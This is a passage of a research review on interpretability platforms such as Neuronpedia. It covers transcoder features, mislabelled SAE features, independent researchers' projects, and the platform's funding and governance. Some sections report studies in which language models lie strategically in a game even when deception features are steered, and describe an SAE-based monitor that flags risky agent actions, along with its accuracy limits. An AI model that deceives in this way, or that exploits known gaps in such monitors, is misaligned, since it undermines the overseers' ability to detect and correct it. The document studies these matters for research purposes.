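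### Transcoder features that are really neurons

Transcoders became popular partly because researchers thought neurons were too hard to interpret. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. Piotrowski also co-wrote circuit-tracer.

One study of 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if its encoder pattern and its direction both closely matched those of the same neuron. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one transcoder. In early layers, they made up a third or less.

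The remaining features looked less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B matched the real MLP's response to small changes in its input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, the neuron features alone scored about the same, and the other features together scored only about 0.05.

Many features also depended on the random numbers at the start of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski twice trained a transcoder with about a million features, and only about 22,000 features appeared both times. That is slightly more than the number of neurons in the layer, which is 20,480 if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

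Neurons can replace the MLPs better than transcoders by one measure. Ameisen and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest neurons worked worse than using transcoders, and Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. They then trained a simple linear correction for the neurons' output, which brought the model's predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did. The neurons still did worse at reconstructing the MLPs' outputs.

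Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked the text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature or neuron. The feature was active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never. In another case, three neurons with mixed meanings were active when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red". The transcoder combined neurons into features specifically for red, although Shabalin and Piotrowski are not sure that the model itself represents such concepts separately.

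Shabalin and Piotrowski's results may also make some of Neuronpedia's graphs look worse than they are. The training experiment used transcoders that keep a fixed number of active features, whereas the Gemma Scope transcoders behind the site's original Gemma-2-2B graphs use JumpReLU. They found that a substantial number of features other than neuron features reappear in JumpReLU transcoders. They also measured only responses to small changes, so a feature that did badly on that test might still predict the effect of a larger intervention.

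## How does a wrong label spread?

A wrong label spreads when people or programs use it without checking the examples behind it. Neuronpedia labels one feature in layer 9 of Llama-3.1-8B "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". But the feature is active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", as Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. A label search for "contrast" would probably miss this feature, and someone who searches for "algorithms" might use it in an experiment about code.

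There appears to be no documented case in which researchers published a claim based on a hosted label and later corrected it because the label was wrong. However, Li and colleagues found that wrong labels distorted the grading of a trained model. For the other routes, there is good evidence that researchers rely on labels, but not that doing so led to a particular false result.

### Choosing features by label

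Most steering experiments begin with a search for suitable features. Goodfire acknowledges that its steering tests depended on good automated labels to choose from.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) used Goodfire's API to find features of Llama 3.3 70B related to deception and role play, and tested whether strengthening or weakening them changed the model's claims to have subjective experience. Any effect would be real whatever the features were called, but linking it to deception requires correct labels. The study also changed random groups of these features together, which reduces the risk from one wrong label but not from a mistake that many labels share. It also tested the features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, but repeating a misconception isn't the same as lying.

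In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested deception labels more directly by having models play a game in which lying about their team helped them win. In a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, though one about secrecy was reliably active. They also used Goodfire's tools to turn deception features in Llama 3.3 70B all the way up or down, and the model still lied, although the same approach stopped it from mentioning bananas.

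DeLeeuw and colleagues call these results preliminary and say the problem could lie in either the labels or the features. The labels could also be accurate but easy to misread. A feature might respond to text *about* deception, such as a story of betrayal, but stay inactive when the model itself writes a plain false statement.

Both studies chose deception features from Goodfire for the same model. If their choices overlapped, the game results are a reason to doubt that the first study's features control deception, but they are not a correction of that study.

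Searches also cover only the features a host has kept. Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B because it considered them harmful. A search for deception features in either SAE could have missed relevant ones even if every remaining label was right.

### Building a story from a graph

The LessWrong post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* compares labels in an attribution graph to variable names in a computer program. A misleading variable name can confuse anyone reading the code, but it doesn't change what the program does. A wrong label likewise changes only the reader's explanation of the graph, not the graph's edges.

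An explanation usually depends on several labels. If each of four labels had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be only a 41% chance that all four were right. The post points out that Anthropic's published graphs show no scores for their labels, so readers can't tell which ones are weakest.

A label based on a feature's strongest examples may also fail to describe its weaker activations. The post describes a feature in Gemma 3 27B whose label concerns Redbubble, a site that sells printed merchandise. The top three examples fit the label, but the fourth seems to come from a honey shop's FAQ, and the eighth is about an Indian bandit. Graphs include features at whatever strength they have on the prompt, so they may show a label that doesn't apply.

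Readers have some protection against wrong labels because they can see which word of the prompt each feature is active on. The experiment that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" protects them better because it tested what the features did, and a wrong name could not have produced that result.

### Copies that keep old labels

Lin's open-source release lets people export activations, labels and other data from one copy of Neuronpedia and import them into another. An imported label stays unchanged until the copy's owner replaces it. Labels exported in March 2025, for example, predate the labelling method that Neuronpedia adopted that June.

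Two hosts can also label the same feature separately. On Neuronpedia, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled one feature of Goodfire's layer-50 SAE for Llama 3.3 70B "correction and feedback".

A reader who looks up a feature from a study that used Goodfire's API may therefore see a different description than the researchers did. Goodfire has closed the API, but other people's datasets still contain its labels. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) used 61,521 features from the same layer-50 SAE, with machine-written labels, to train small add-ons that help a model describe its own activations.

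### Training and grading models on hosted labels

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model can learn to describe its own internal workings, and whether it does so better than other models can. In their main experiment, a model received a feature's direction in place of a word and had to write what the feature responds to. The features came from SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, and the labels came from Neuronpedia, which had them for every layer but one. The labels had several uses:

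- **Training:** they were the answers that the model learned to give.
- **Testing:** they were the "gold" answers for 1,550 features held out of training, 50 from each layer. GPT-4.1 mini rated how closely the model's descriptions matched them.
- **Scoring:** they helped to train a simulator, the scoring model in the simulation method described earlier.

For a feature with direction $v$ in layer $\ell$, training minimised

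$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\left[\log p(E\mid v,\ell)\right]$$

where $E$ is the hosted label and $p$ is the probability that the model gives it. Nothing in this formula refers to the feature's examples. If the label is wrong, training makes the wrong description more likely.

The trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with Neuronpedia. On the simulator's test, its descriptions reached an average correlation of 0.451 with the real activations, slightly above the 0.433 for Neuronpedia's labels. Li and colleagues attribute the higher score to noise in the labels. A model can perform better than its training data if the mistakes are scattered, because it learns the more regular pattern in the correct labels. It would still learn any mistake that the original labelling model made repeatedly. The simulator isn't a fully independent test, since it was trained on labels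 from the same site, although the activations it has to predict are real.

#### The 100 failures

Li and colleagues then examined 100 of the trained model's descriptions that GPT-4.1 mini had given the lowest possible score.

| Main cause of the low score | Share |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's label was wrong or ambiguous | 43.5% |
| The trained model was wrong | 27% |
| The feature was active too rarely to describe easily | 18% |
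| GPT-4.1 mini misjudged the match | 11% |

In one of these cases, the trained model correctly described the "rather than" feature as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", but scored zero because its description didn't match Neuronpedia's label.

The 27% figure is a low estimate of the model's mistakes. Li and colleagues also count the rarely active features as model errors, though more excusable ones, which raises the model's share to 45%, about the same as the labels' share.

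The table covers selected failures rather than a random sample, and bad labels are likely to be overrepresented among disagreements, so the 43.5% figure does not estimate the share of bad labels across Neuronpedia. The sample also leaves out cases where the label and the model were wrong in the same way, because those would have received high scores. If a fifth of the reference labels were wrong, a model that described every feature correctly would score about 80%, while one that had learned to copy the labeller's mistakes could score higher.

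Wrong labels affect the study's main conclusion less than its scores, because Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than Qwen3-8B did when both were tested with the same flawed labels. Two other experiments used no feature labels. In one, models predicted how their output would change if researchers replaced some of their activations. Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself were exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a Llama model trained on the same task.

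One remedy might be to train on a much smaller set of checked labels. With only 1,024 labels per layer, 0.8% of the full training set, the model still reached 71% of its final score for agreement with Neuronpedia and 80% of its final simulator score. Meng and colleagues took this approach when they filtered Neuronpedia's labels before training on them.

### The nearest thing to a correction

The debate over the steering benchmark *AxBench* comes closest to a published correction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) started from lists of SAE labels and had GPT-4o mini write examples of each concept. Most of the competing methods learned the concept from those examples.

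Wrong labels therefore put only SAEs at a disadvantage. If the test had included the "rather than" feature, the other methods would have learned to bring up algorithms to match its label. The SAE feature would have kept promoting contrasts and scored zero.

According to Jørgensen and Hansen, Wu and colleagues tested SAEs with many features active at once because Neuronpedia had already labelled those. Earlier work had suggested that SAEs with fewer active features work better for steering, though Jørgensen and Hansen's results cast doubt on that.

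Jørgensen and Hansen changed the feature selection and steering strengths as well as the labels, so their better steering scores can't show how much of the original problem came from wrong labels.

Other studies suggest that the choice of features matters. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most features either respond clearly to certain inputs or clearly affect the output, but few do both. After the study removed features with little effect on the output, SAEs were the best activation-changing method in one layer and reached 90.7% of the best method's performance in another.

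*From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model judge which features would steer well, using evidence about each feature's effects as well as its AxBench label. Across different cut-offs, this selection scored 23.2% better than using all the features and 30.5% better than the earlier filter. This implies that the earlier filter did slightly worse than no filter in this test, so its benefit may depend on the setting. AxBench's low scores for SAEs probably had several causes, and nobody has yet measured how much wrong labels contributed.

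### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to show where a label came from. Neuronpedia names the method and the model that produced each label, but this helps only if visitors can also check the label. One page for a feature in layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B lists GPT-4o mini as the source of the label "concepts related to the interpretation and understanding of machine learning models". The page shows "No Known Activations" instead of example texts, though its other figures imply that the feature was active on nearly 400 tokens of the original sample. The feature's top logits are mostly forms of "explain", so it may concern explanations in general.

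*Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) had the same problem. Swift and Psounis used SAE features to pick 100 useful training examples from much larger collections, then looked up the four most important features on Neuronpedia. Three had no stored examples, and one of those had no label either. The fourth was labeled "numbers after quotes", but its examples included the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's". The labels were not used to choose the training examples, so they could not have affected the results, but they made the choice harder for people to audit. Swift and Psounis considered the cost of generating new labels a barrier.

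Testing counterexamples takes a few minutes per feature. For the "rather than" feature, a visitor could try a sentence about sorting algorithms that contains no contrast, and a recipe that says to use butter rather than oil. If only the recipe activates the feature, the label is wrong. Such testing is practical for the handful of features behind a published claim, but not for a whole SAE.

A second review can cover more features. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which looks for kinds of text that one language model handles better than another, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write each label, then check it against the examples and either keep it, replace it or reject the feature. The researchers corrected the remaining mistakes by hand and dropped features they couldn't label accurately. This manual work would be far too slow for 50 million features.

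Relabelling is fairly cheap. EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, 50 million features would cost about $43,000 or $283,000. Checking the new labels would cost extra. Old labels can also remain in use. One Neuronpedia page shows the short label "article corrections" beside a more detailed, user-requested label that specifies correction notices in scholarly articles.

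**Votes** cost the host little, but few of the site's millions of features are likely to attract many.

Dataset versions that don't change let other researchers see exactly what a study used. A paper can give the model, SAE and feature number, quote the label with its method and date, and save the examples. But these versions also preserve mistakes, so the host needs to publish a list of corrections too.

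**Measuring consistency before labelling** could prevent some bad labels from appearing at all. The LessWrong post proposes comparing the words around the most active token in each of a feature's $k$ top examples:

$$C=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{a<b}\cos(e_a,e_b)$$

Here $e_a$ is an embedding of the words from example $a$, and $C$ is the average similarity of all the pairs. A program that needs little compute would label features with consistent words at or just after the peak, a stronger model would label features whose pattern appears only in the wider passage, and people would examine the rest. The post's author has not yet tested the proposal, which came from an experiment on 40 features in which labels from three methods all scored close to chance.

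The most cautious approach is to use hosted labels only as a cross-check. Tatsat and Shater (2026) do this in *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with external tools. Their monitor reads an agent's SAE features just before the agent acts and predicts whether the agent needs a tool and how risky the action will be. For a small number of important features, they collect the top examples, have a language model write a label, and check the label against the examples. They consult Neuronpedia's descriptions where available but do not treat them as ground truth.

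Accurate labels are especially important for this monitor because it gives up some accuracy to be readable. It correctly predicted whether Gemma 3 27B needed a tool 71.4% of the time, while a simpler monitor that read the raw activations was right 81.0% of the time. Tatsat and Shater prefer the SAE version because reviewers can see which features led to a warning. Some of the main features for risky actions have clearly relevant labels, such as "password formats and examples". Another is labeled "motivation / overcoming challenges", and a reviewer would have to read its examples to tell whether the label is wrong or the monitor is relying on something irrelevant.

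## What have non-specialists and independent researchers done with them?

Independent researchers have used hosted platforms mainly to run small exploratory studies and to build more tools. Some came from other fields, but most of those with public results could already program. There is much less evidence that people without technical skills have discovered anything by browsing. Players of Neuronpedia's 2023 game did not need to code, but they labeled single neurons and did not test claims about how a model works.

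### What hosting makes easier, and what it doesn't

A visitor to a hosted platform doesn't need a GPU, and doesn't have to write code or spend hours computing dashboards. Sharing is also easier because features, attention heads, graphs and lists have their own links. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the 2024 launch post, presents these links as a way to help researchers reach agreement. Before then, people kept SAEs and their data in different places and in very different formats.

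For specialists, the platforms mainly save time. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes a plan to train Jacobian lenses for the models the reviewer's team uses most, then adds that Neuronpedia had already done it.

Gaps in coverage remain a problem. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how models represent abstract concepts, links to Neuronpedia pages for features in Gemma 3 4B. The site covered only layers 9, 16, 22 and 29, so the study's best features were often missing and it links to the best available ones instead. Anyone who needs a new set of features still has to train an SAE. *ConceptTracer* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring individual neurons, notes that this takes a lot of computing.

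Lin expects the faster interp-engine to let Neuronpedia host larger models, but no outside host can run closed models such as Claude.

Visitors also can't learn what counts as evidence just by using a hosted platform. A Northeastern University (2026) course pairs PhD students from outside computer science with computer science students and a mentor to study how models represent concepts from other fields. According to the course notes, students can use Neuronpedia without understanding how SAEs are trained, but the course still requires Python, linear algebra and deep learning.

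A class exercise at Northeastern University starts from an observation made with the logit lens. When a model translates French into Chinese, its middle layers seem to produce English words, which a website can show in seconds. The model might use English as an internal common language. But the matrix that turns activations into words might favour English, or the effect might come from how the model splits text into tokens. Students have to design an experiment for each alternative to work out which explanation is right.

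### Counting patterns in attribution graphs

Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, applied a method from systems biology to attribution graphs. Biologists look for "network motifs", small patterns of connections that occur more often than chance would predict. They count each pattern in the real network, then in many randomly rewired versions of it:

$$Z_i=\frac{N_i-\bar N_i}{\sigma_i}$$

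Here $N_i$ is the real count of pattern $i$, and $\bar N_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of its counts in the random networks.

In *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, Kenney counted how often each of the 16 possible three-node patterns appears in 99 graphs from Neuronpedia, which had between 24 and 433 nodes. He compared each graph with 1,000 random versions of it. The feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B, was unusually common in every graph, with an average $Z$ of 25.7. In the Dallas graph, for example, the word "state" feeds a layer-1 feature and a layer-2 feature, and the layer-1 feature also feeds the layer-2 one.

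This number is probably inflated. Influence in an attribution graph only runs forwards, so any three nodes that are all connected to one another must form a feedforward loop. A fair comparison needs random graphs that also run only forwards. Kenney says that his did, but he also reports that the real graphs had far fewer cycles and two-way connections than the random ones, and no three-node cycles at all. Graphs that run only forwards can't contain cycles or two-way connections, so at least some of the random graphs must not have met this condition. Part of the excess of feedforward loops may therefore reflect the direction of the edges.

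*A Path Already Walked* (2026), a workshop paper on methods that interpretability could borrow from neuroscience, also suggests counting motifs. As a control, it specifies random graphs that preserve layer order and density. Rerunning Kenney's analysis with this control would show how much of the result those two properties explain.

Kenney's profiles were similar for all kinds of task, from arithmetic to creative writing. He found differences in how strongly particular patterns stood out, but he treats his observations about individual tasks as tentative because the categories were rough and the samples small.

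Hosting mostly made this project quicker, since Kenney could have generated the graphs of open-weight models himself with circuit-tracer and a GPU. He also used graphs of Claude Haiku, which he could not have made and which were available to outsiders only because Anthropic had published them.

### Using one model to describe another's features

Francesco Zaffino, who has a background in health, followed up on Lin and Chanin's unexplained finding that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can sometimes describe an SAE feature. In *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language*, Zaffino asked whether Gemma's NLA could also describe features from a Qwen model.

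The two models represent text with different lists of numbers, so Zaffino ran 1,000 Wikipedia sentences through both and fitted a linear conversion from Qwen's activations to Gemma's. He then converted the directions of 45 Qwen features and gave them to Gemma's verbalizer. For comparison, Qwen's own verbalizer described the original directions. The score for feature $i$ was

$$L_i=\cos(g_i,q_i)-\frac{1}{44}\sum_{j\ne i}\cos(g_i,q_j)$$

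where $g_i$ and $q_i$ are embeddings of the Gemma and Qwen descriptions. A positive score means that Gemma's description was closer to Qwen's description of the same feature than to its descriptions of the other 44. Subtracting the average matters because all NLA descriptions have a similar format.

The average score was 0.163. It rose to 0.209 when Zaffino mixed each direction with an average Gemma activation, to make it look more like the verbalizer's usual input.

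This is good evidence that some meaning survived the conversion, but perhaps only the general subject. The features covered subjects as different as war, music, cooking and religion, so a vague description could still score well. The description of one feature that Neuronpedia labels "food and recipes" was about cooking mushrooms. In *SAE it out loud*, an earlier version of the post, Gemma's descriptions of a feature labelled "fashion and style" mentioned Angelina Jolie and Victoria Beckham, but Qwen's description mentioned neither. A harder test would use several features from the same subject, such as baking, frying and restaurant reviews.

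Zaffino took the labels from Neuronpedia's downloads but didn't need them, because the score doesn't use them. The site's larger contribution was the original puzzle and Lin and Chanin's public request for someone to test it properly.

### Training an autoencoder on a laptop

Caleb DeLeeuw, who also led *The Secret Agenda*, the study of deception labels described earlier, trained an NLA for Google's small Gemma 4 E2B model on a laptop graphics card with 4 GB of memory. DeLeeuw made this possible by compressing the model and training only a small set of added weights.

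The first version ran, but its reconstructor had barely learned to use the descriptions. *Gemma-4-E2B NLA AR (Activation Reconstructor)* (Solshine, 2026), which DeLeeuw published under a username, reports these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Similarity between original and reconstructed activations | 0.438 |
| Change after paraphrasing the description | 0.014 |
| Change after deleting one claim from it | 0.001 |
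| Matching reconstructions to the right original, out of 50 | 1 or 2, about chance |

The reconstructor had mostly learned what a typical activation looks like. DeLeeuw warns that the first row alone could make the descriptions seem fairly accurate, and recommends running the other tests on any NLA.

DeLeeuw also compared the descriptions with those from Anthropic's NLA for Gemma 3 27B. Claude rated Anthropic's better in 49 of 50 cases, and Gemini did so in 48 of 49. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the cheap training from that of the smaller model. According to Solshine's notes on the research checkpoints, later versions reliably pick up the general domain of a text but not yet its finer content.

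This work depended little on hosting. DeLeeuw needed Google's published model and Anthropic's published method, and Neuronpedia mainly publicized the result. The site does host a small NLA that Andy Xu trained for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Neuronpedia found that the NLA worked surprisingly well for simple concepts but could not reproduce harder results, such as the model planning a rhyme in advance.

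### Tools for other researchers

Melissa Wessel built NP-Feature-Compare, a website that shows two Neuronpedia features side by side. Lin and colleagues demonstrate it with one feature from the base version of Gemma 3 4B and one from the version trained for chat. The site is quicker than opening the features in two browser tabs, but it depends completely on the hosted pages. Users also have to establish for themselves that the two features correspond.

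Zach Goldfine, who was learning interpretability from an online course, made a program that helps AI agents repeat published experiments on other models. Goldfine first tested it with a draft replication of an Anthropic paper about emotion concepts, using six open models. Davide Zani's InterpKit lets users run common experiments with one-line commands. Both tools make the coding easier, but they run on the user's own computer, so users still have to supply the hardware.

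*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a forum version of the clustering work described earlier, measures how each feature responds to varied prompts and groups features that behave alike. The simplified versions of two graphs about capital cities averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. The method scored better on interpretability measures than clustering by direction, but two closely related examples are too few to show that it works in general.

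### Papers that find features through a catalogue

Academic researchers also use the site as a reference. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) used a statistical method to find features that predicted a concept, then looked up their Neuronpedia descriptions and chose by hand which ones to steer. This is safer than starting by searching labels, because the features had already been shown to predict the concept in real text. A wrong label could still lead the researchers to reject a useful feature or misinterpret its effect.

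A catalogue entry may also fail in a new setting. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) tested four recipes from Neuronary, a separate catalogue of single neurons to steer. The goal was to make the model play a fictional character who was guarded but warm. The "Partner" neuron made the model insert words such as "partner", and "Sleepy" made it mention sleep. "Secret obsession" produced repetitive nonsense, and "Second Guesser" made the model repeat the prompt or drop the character.

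The researchers then searched for neurons themselves by comparing guarded and eager replies, which at first worked no better. After they rewrote the replies in the character's own voice, they found a neuron that produced coherent, cold refusals when steered in one direction and effusive warmth in the other. The entries they had tried first didn't produce the social behaviour their names suggested, though they weren't necessarily wrong, since "Partner" did promote that word.

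### People with no technical background

The best evidence about ordinary users comes from a chat page that Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn built at the MIT Media Lab. It shows how strongly a Llama model's activations express six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. Their paper, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), describes Neuronpedia as a platform for people with a technical background.

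The 246 participants predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions, talked to it, and then rated how it had behaved. Some saw no display, some saw a fixed one, and some saw one that changed after each message. Both displays improved participants' judgements by about a third of a standard deviation and made participants less overconfident. The changing display worked better than the fixed one.

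The researchers had chosen the six traits and checked the scores against instructions written to produce different levels of each, so participants didn't have to search for features or interpret examples. The trial therefore shows that non-specialists can use information from inside a model after experts have selected and tested it, but not that they could find reliable information among 50 million features. The same lab later worked with Neuronpedia on Drift Calibrator.

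### What the usage figures count

In June 2025, Lin reported a record of 100,000 API calls in one day. An API call is a single request from a program, so one person can make thousands. Downloading features one at a time from six SAEs with 16,384 features each would take 98,304 calls. In May 2026, Lin and Chanin asked people not to "hammer the API" this way and pointed them to the bulk downloads.

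Visitors had made over 7,000 graphs by August 2025. That count comes closer to measuring people using the tools, but one person can make several graphs, for example by changing one word of a prompt and trying again.

These numbers show that people use the platform, but not how many people use it or whether they learned anything true. The team has limited information too. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin polled readers about which models they used for research, to decide which of the more than 20 models running live mattered most.

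### Easy stories and cheap submissions

When an interface makes graphs easy to explore, users can easily stop before testing their interpretations. Kenney, for example, divides the Dallas graph into three stages, in which the model identifies the key words, works out the answer, and suppresses a more general one. The account is plausible, but it rests on a few strong connections in one graph, and Kenney reports no experiment that changed the features to test it.

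AI agents add to the problem because they can produce a tool or a study cheaply. Lin and colleagues say that starting a project often takes just a few dollars and a good prompt. The results are hard to find and organise, so in April 2026 the team opened Interpretability Explorer, a public map of tools, papers and replications that anyone can contribute to.

A month later, Lin and Chanin published a list of open problems, including the need for NLA tests that are hard to game. They asked contributors not to paste a problem into Claude or Codex and send back the answer. They don't object to all use of AI. Neuronpedia had encouraged people to use coding agents on the site's software since March 2025, and Lin built interp-engine with AI help, but could check interp-engine's output against other programs. An explanation of what a feature means is harder to check, so a reviewer may have to spend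 far more time on it than the contributor did.

LessWrong, the forum where Kenney and Zaffino posted their work, automatically rejected Kenney's post and Zaffino's first version under its rules on AI-written text. In his later version, which has no rejection notice, Zaffino says he used Claude heavily on the code and checked each part by hand. Such a filter is a poor guide to quality because it screens for how someone wrote a post and can't detect problems like the one in Kenney's random graphs.

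Lin and colleagues defend open access by arguing that people from other fields bring methods that interpretability researchers and AI agents are unlikely to try. Kenney's project only partly supports this, because Anthropic's researchers had already noticed feedforward loops in their graphs and cited the biologist Uri Alon's work on them. Kenney added a count across many graphs, a step towards the more systematic analysis that the 2025 joint review had called for.

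Outsiders can also check specialists' claims, as the post *J-Lens* did with the GPT-2 comparison described earlier. That work needed no host because GPT-2 runs on an ordinary computer, but a hosted lens lets other people try the same comparison on models they couldn't run themselves.

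## Who pays for the platforms, and who decides what they host?

Donors pay for Neuronpedia, and the few people who run it decide what goes on it. Grants whose amounts are public total about $167,000, but Neuronpedia gives no amounts for Anthropic and several other supporters. Goodfire has raised $200 million from investors and no longer offers a public browser.

### Neuronpedia's donors

Lin paid for the first version himself. In July 2023 he received $2,500 through Manifund, a charity that gives people called regrantors a budget to donate to projects they choose. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes this as Neuronpedia's first funding. The donor, Austin Chen of Manifund, wrote on the project's page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, that he meant the money as a reward for work Lin had already done, which he thought would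 cost $10,000–20,000 at market rates. He liked the website but wasn't sure that a labelling game would help AI safety.

Soon afterwards Lin confirmed a $25,000 grant from a funder that the page calls only "EV". This was probably the three-month grant from an effective-altruism fund that supported the game later that year. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good.)

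By February 9, 2024, the grants had run out and Lin was paying the bills again. He asked Manifund's donors for $250,000 to cover a year, which he considered close to the minimum. His monthly estimates come to these yearly amounts:

- $90,000 for taxes;
- $60,000–84,000 for living costs;
- $36,000–60,000 for servers and databases;
- $36,000 for contractors and other help.

At the time, Neuronpedia covered only GPT-2 Small, which could more or less run without a GPU. Lin was working more than 70 hours a week and doing every job himself, from coding to looking for grants. Manifund's donors didn't fund the request, and Lin's account there shows only the original $2,500.

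In 2024, Lin reported support from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on AI risk and other long-term dangers, but he didn't say how much. The fund had also supported Hoagy Cunningham, whose SAE features had been part of the game. In their report *May 2023 to March 2024*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) announced a somewhat higher bar for the fund's interpretability grants because other funders had become more interested in the field.

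The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) contains the largest public funding figure, a recommended grant of $133,000 to Decode Research from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Twelve advisers estimated how useful more money would be to each applicant, and Tallinn decided how much weight to give each adviser. Decode's share was about 0.7% of the $19 million recommended in total. According to the announcement, some of the grants might fall through, but Lin thanked the fund in March 2025, so the money presumably arrived.

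Decode also made two requests on Manifund for particular jobs. The first was for computing to make and label 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Decode had already made about a fifth of them. According to Manifund's page, the two sides had agreed on an amount, but the page doesn't give it. Neel Nanda, who created Neuroscope and leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, expected to pay at least part of it from his regranting budget. Manifund's list of his donations doesn't include it, so the money may have come another way. The list does include $6,800 for the second request, which was to support SAELens and other Decode projects. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* dates that donation to August 2025.

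| Funder | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund (Chen) | July 2023 | $2,500 |
| "EV" | 2023 | $25,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2024 | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 2024 or later | Not stated |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn) | 2024 | $133,000 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | By March 2025 | Not stated |
| Manifund (Nanda) | August 2025 | $6,800 |
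| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | By November 2026 | Not stated |
| Anthropic | By November 2026 | Not stated |

The publicly disclosed funding covers three years but totals less than Lin's minimum budget for one year. Most of the money since 2024 has therefore probably come from funders whose amounts aren't public. Neuronpedia also doesn't say whether the support from Anthropic, one of these funders, is cash, computing or something else.

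### A very small organisation

Decode Research, which builds and runs Neuronpedia, has a fiscal sponsor called Ashgro, a charity that receives and manages donations for the project so that Decode Research doesn't have to become a charity itself. Ashgro received Tallinn's grant and also receives gifts from the public. The only donor named on the public donation page, *Decode*, is David Chanin, who now develops SAELens and co-writes many of Neuronpedia's announcements.

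Decode has always depended on very few people. The three people named in the Gemma Scope request are Lin, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, though he still suggests features for the site. Tigges had decided to leave by the August 2025 grant. In a comment on Manifund, Nanda said he was sorry about this because Tigges was the main member of the team with a research background. Nanda had asked Chanin to apply for the grant, and hoped Chanin's research experience would complement Lin's engineering.

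This affects the site's quality as well as its survival. Someone has to judge whether a new labelling method or score makes sense before thousands of visitors use it, and an engineer could easily miss the problems with scores described earlier. Chanin provides some of the needed expertise, having worked on feature absorption, one of the reasons features miss relevant text.

People outside the team also contribute. Chanin and colleagues credit Michael Hanna with extending circuit-tracer to more models, and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and Clément Dumas with software that ran many of the site's models in early 2026. This help lets the small team do more, but these contributors have other commitments and may stop at any time. The site's terms still describe Lin as its primary contributor.

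Decode Research does not appear to have a public list of directors or a written policy on what Neuronpedia will host, refuse or remove. Ashgro, as a charity, must have directors, but there is no sign that they choose models or methods. The 2024 funding request included a plan with deadlines, in which Lin offered to publish two technical notes that year, each with three case studies of how Neuronpedia had sped up research. Manifund's donors didn't fund the plan, so he had no obligation to them to publish the notes.

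### Getting work onto the site

Visitors can add a label, a steering direction or an attribution graph without permission, but they need the team's agreement to add a new set of SAEs or a new kind of tool. In May 2026, Lin and Chanin invited researchers to get in touch if they had a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to share, and to submit improvements to the training method as code on GitHub. In July, Neuronpedia asked for more Jacobian lenses, especially for larger models and for model families it didn't yet cover.

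Someone with a new kind of SAE can also produce the dashboards on a private copy of Neuronpedia and export them for the team to add to its public collection.

The team's time seems to limit what Neuronpedia hosts more than any rule does. A standard SAE fits the existing pages, but a new method may need a new kind of page. When Neuronpedia added the AxBench data, for example, Lin's team had to build a way to search and browse "concepts". Lin wrote in 2025 that such collaborations didn't scale well, because his team had to write the code and then check it with the researchers. He hoped that open-sourcing the site would let researchers write the technical parts themselves. This arrangement probably favours groups with enough staff to deliver finished code, even if nobody intends it to.

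### Rationing and saved prompts

Neuronpedia limits how much each person can use its live tools because they need GPUs. In May 2026, the default limit for the NLAs was 120 explanation requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, for a maximum of 1,920 tokens an hour. At that rate, describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take more than five hours.

Researchers can ask for a higher limit by email. The team has published no criteria for these requests, so access to large amounts of free computing depends on its judgement. The limits may have risen since May. Lin said in August that the faster interp-engine made it possible to raise them and to accept longer texts.

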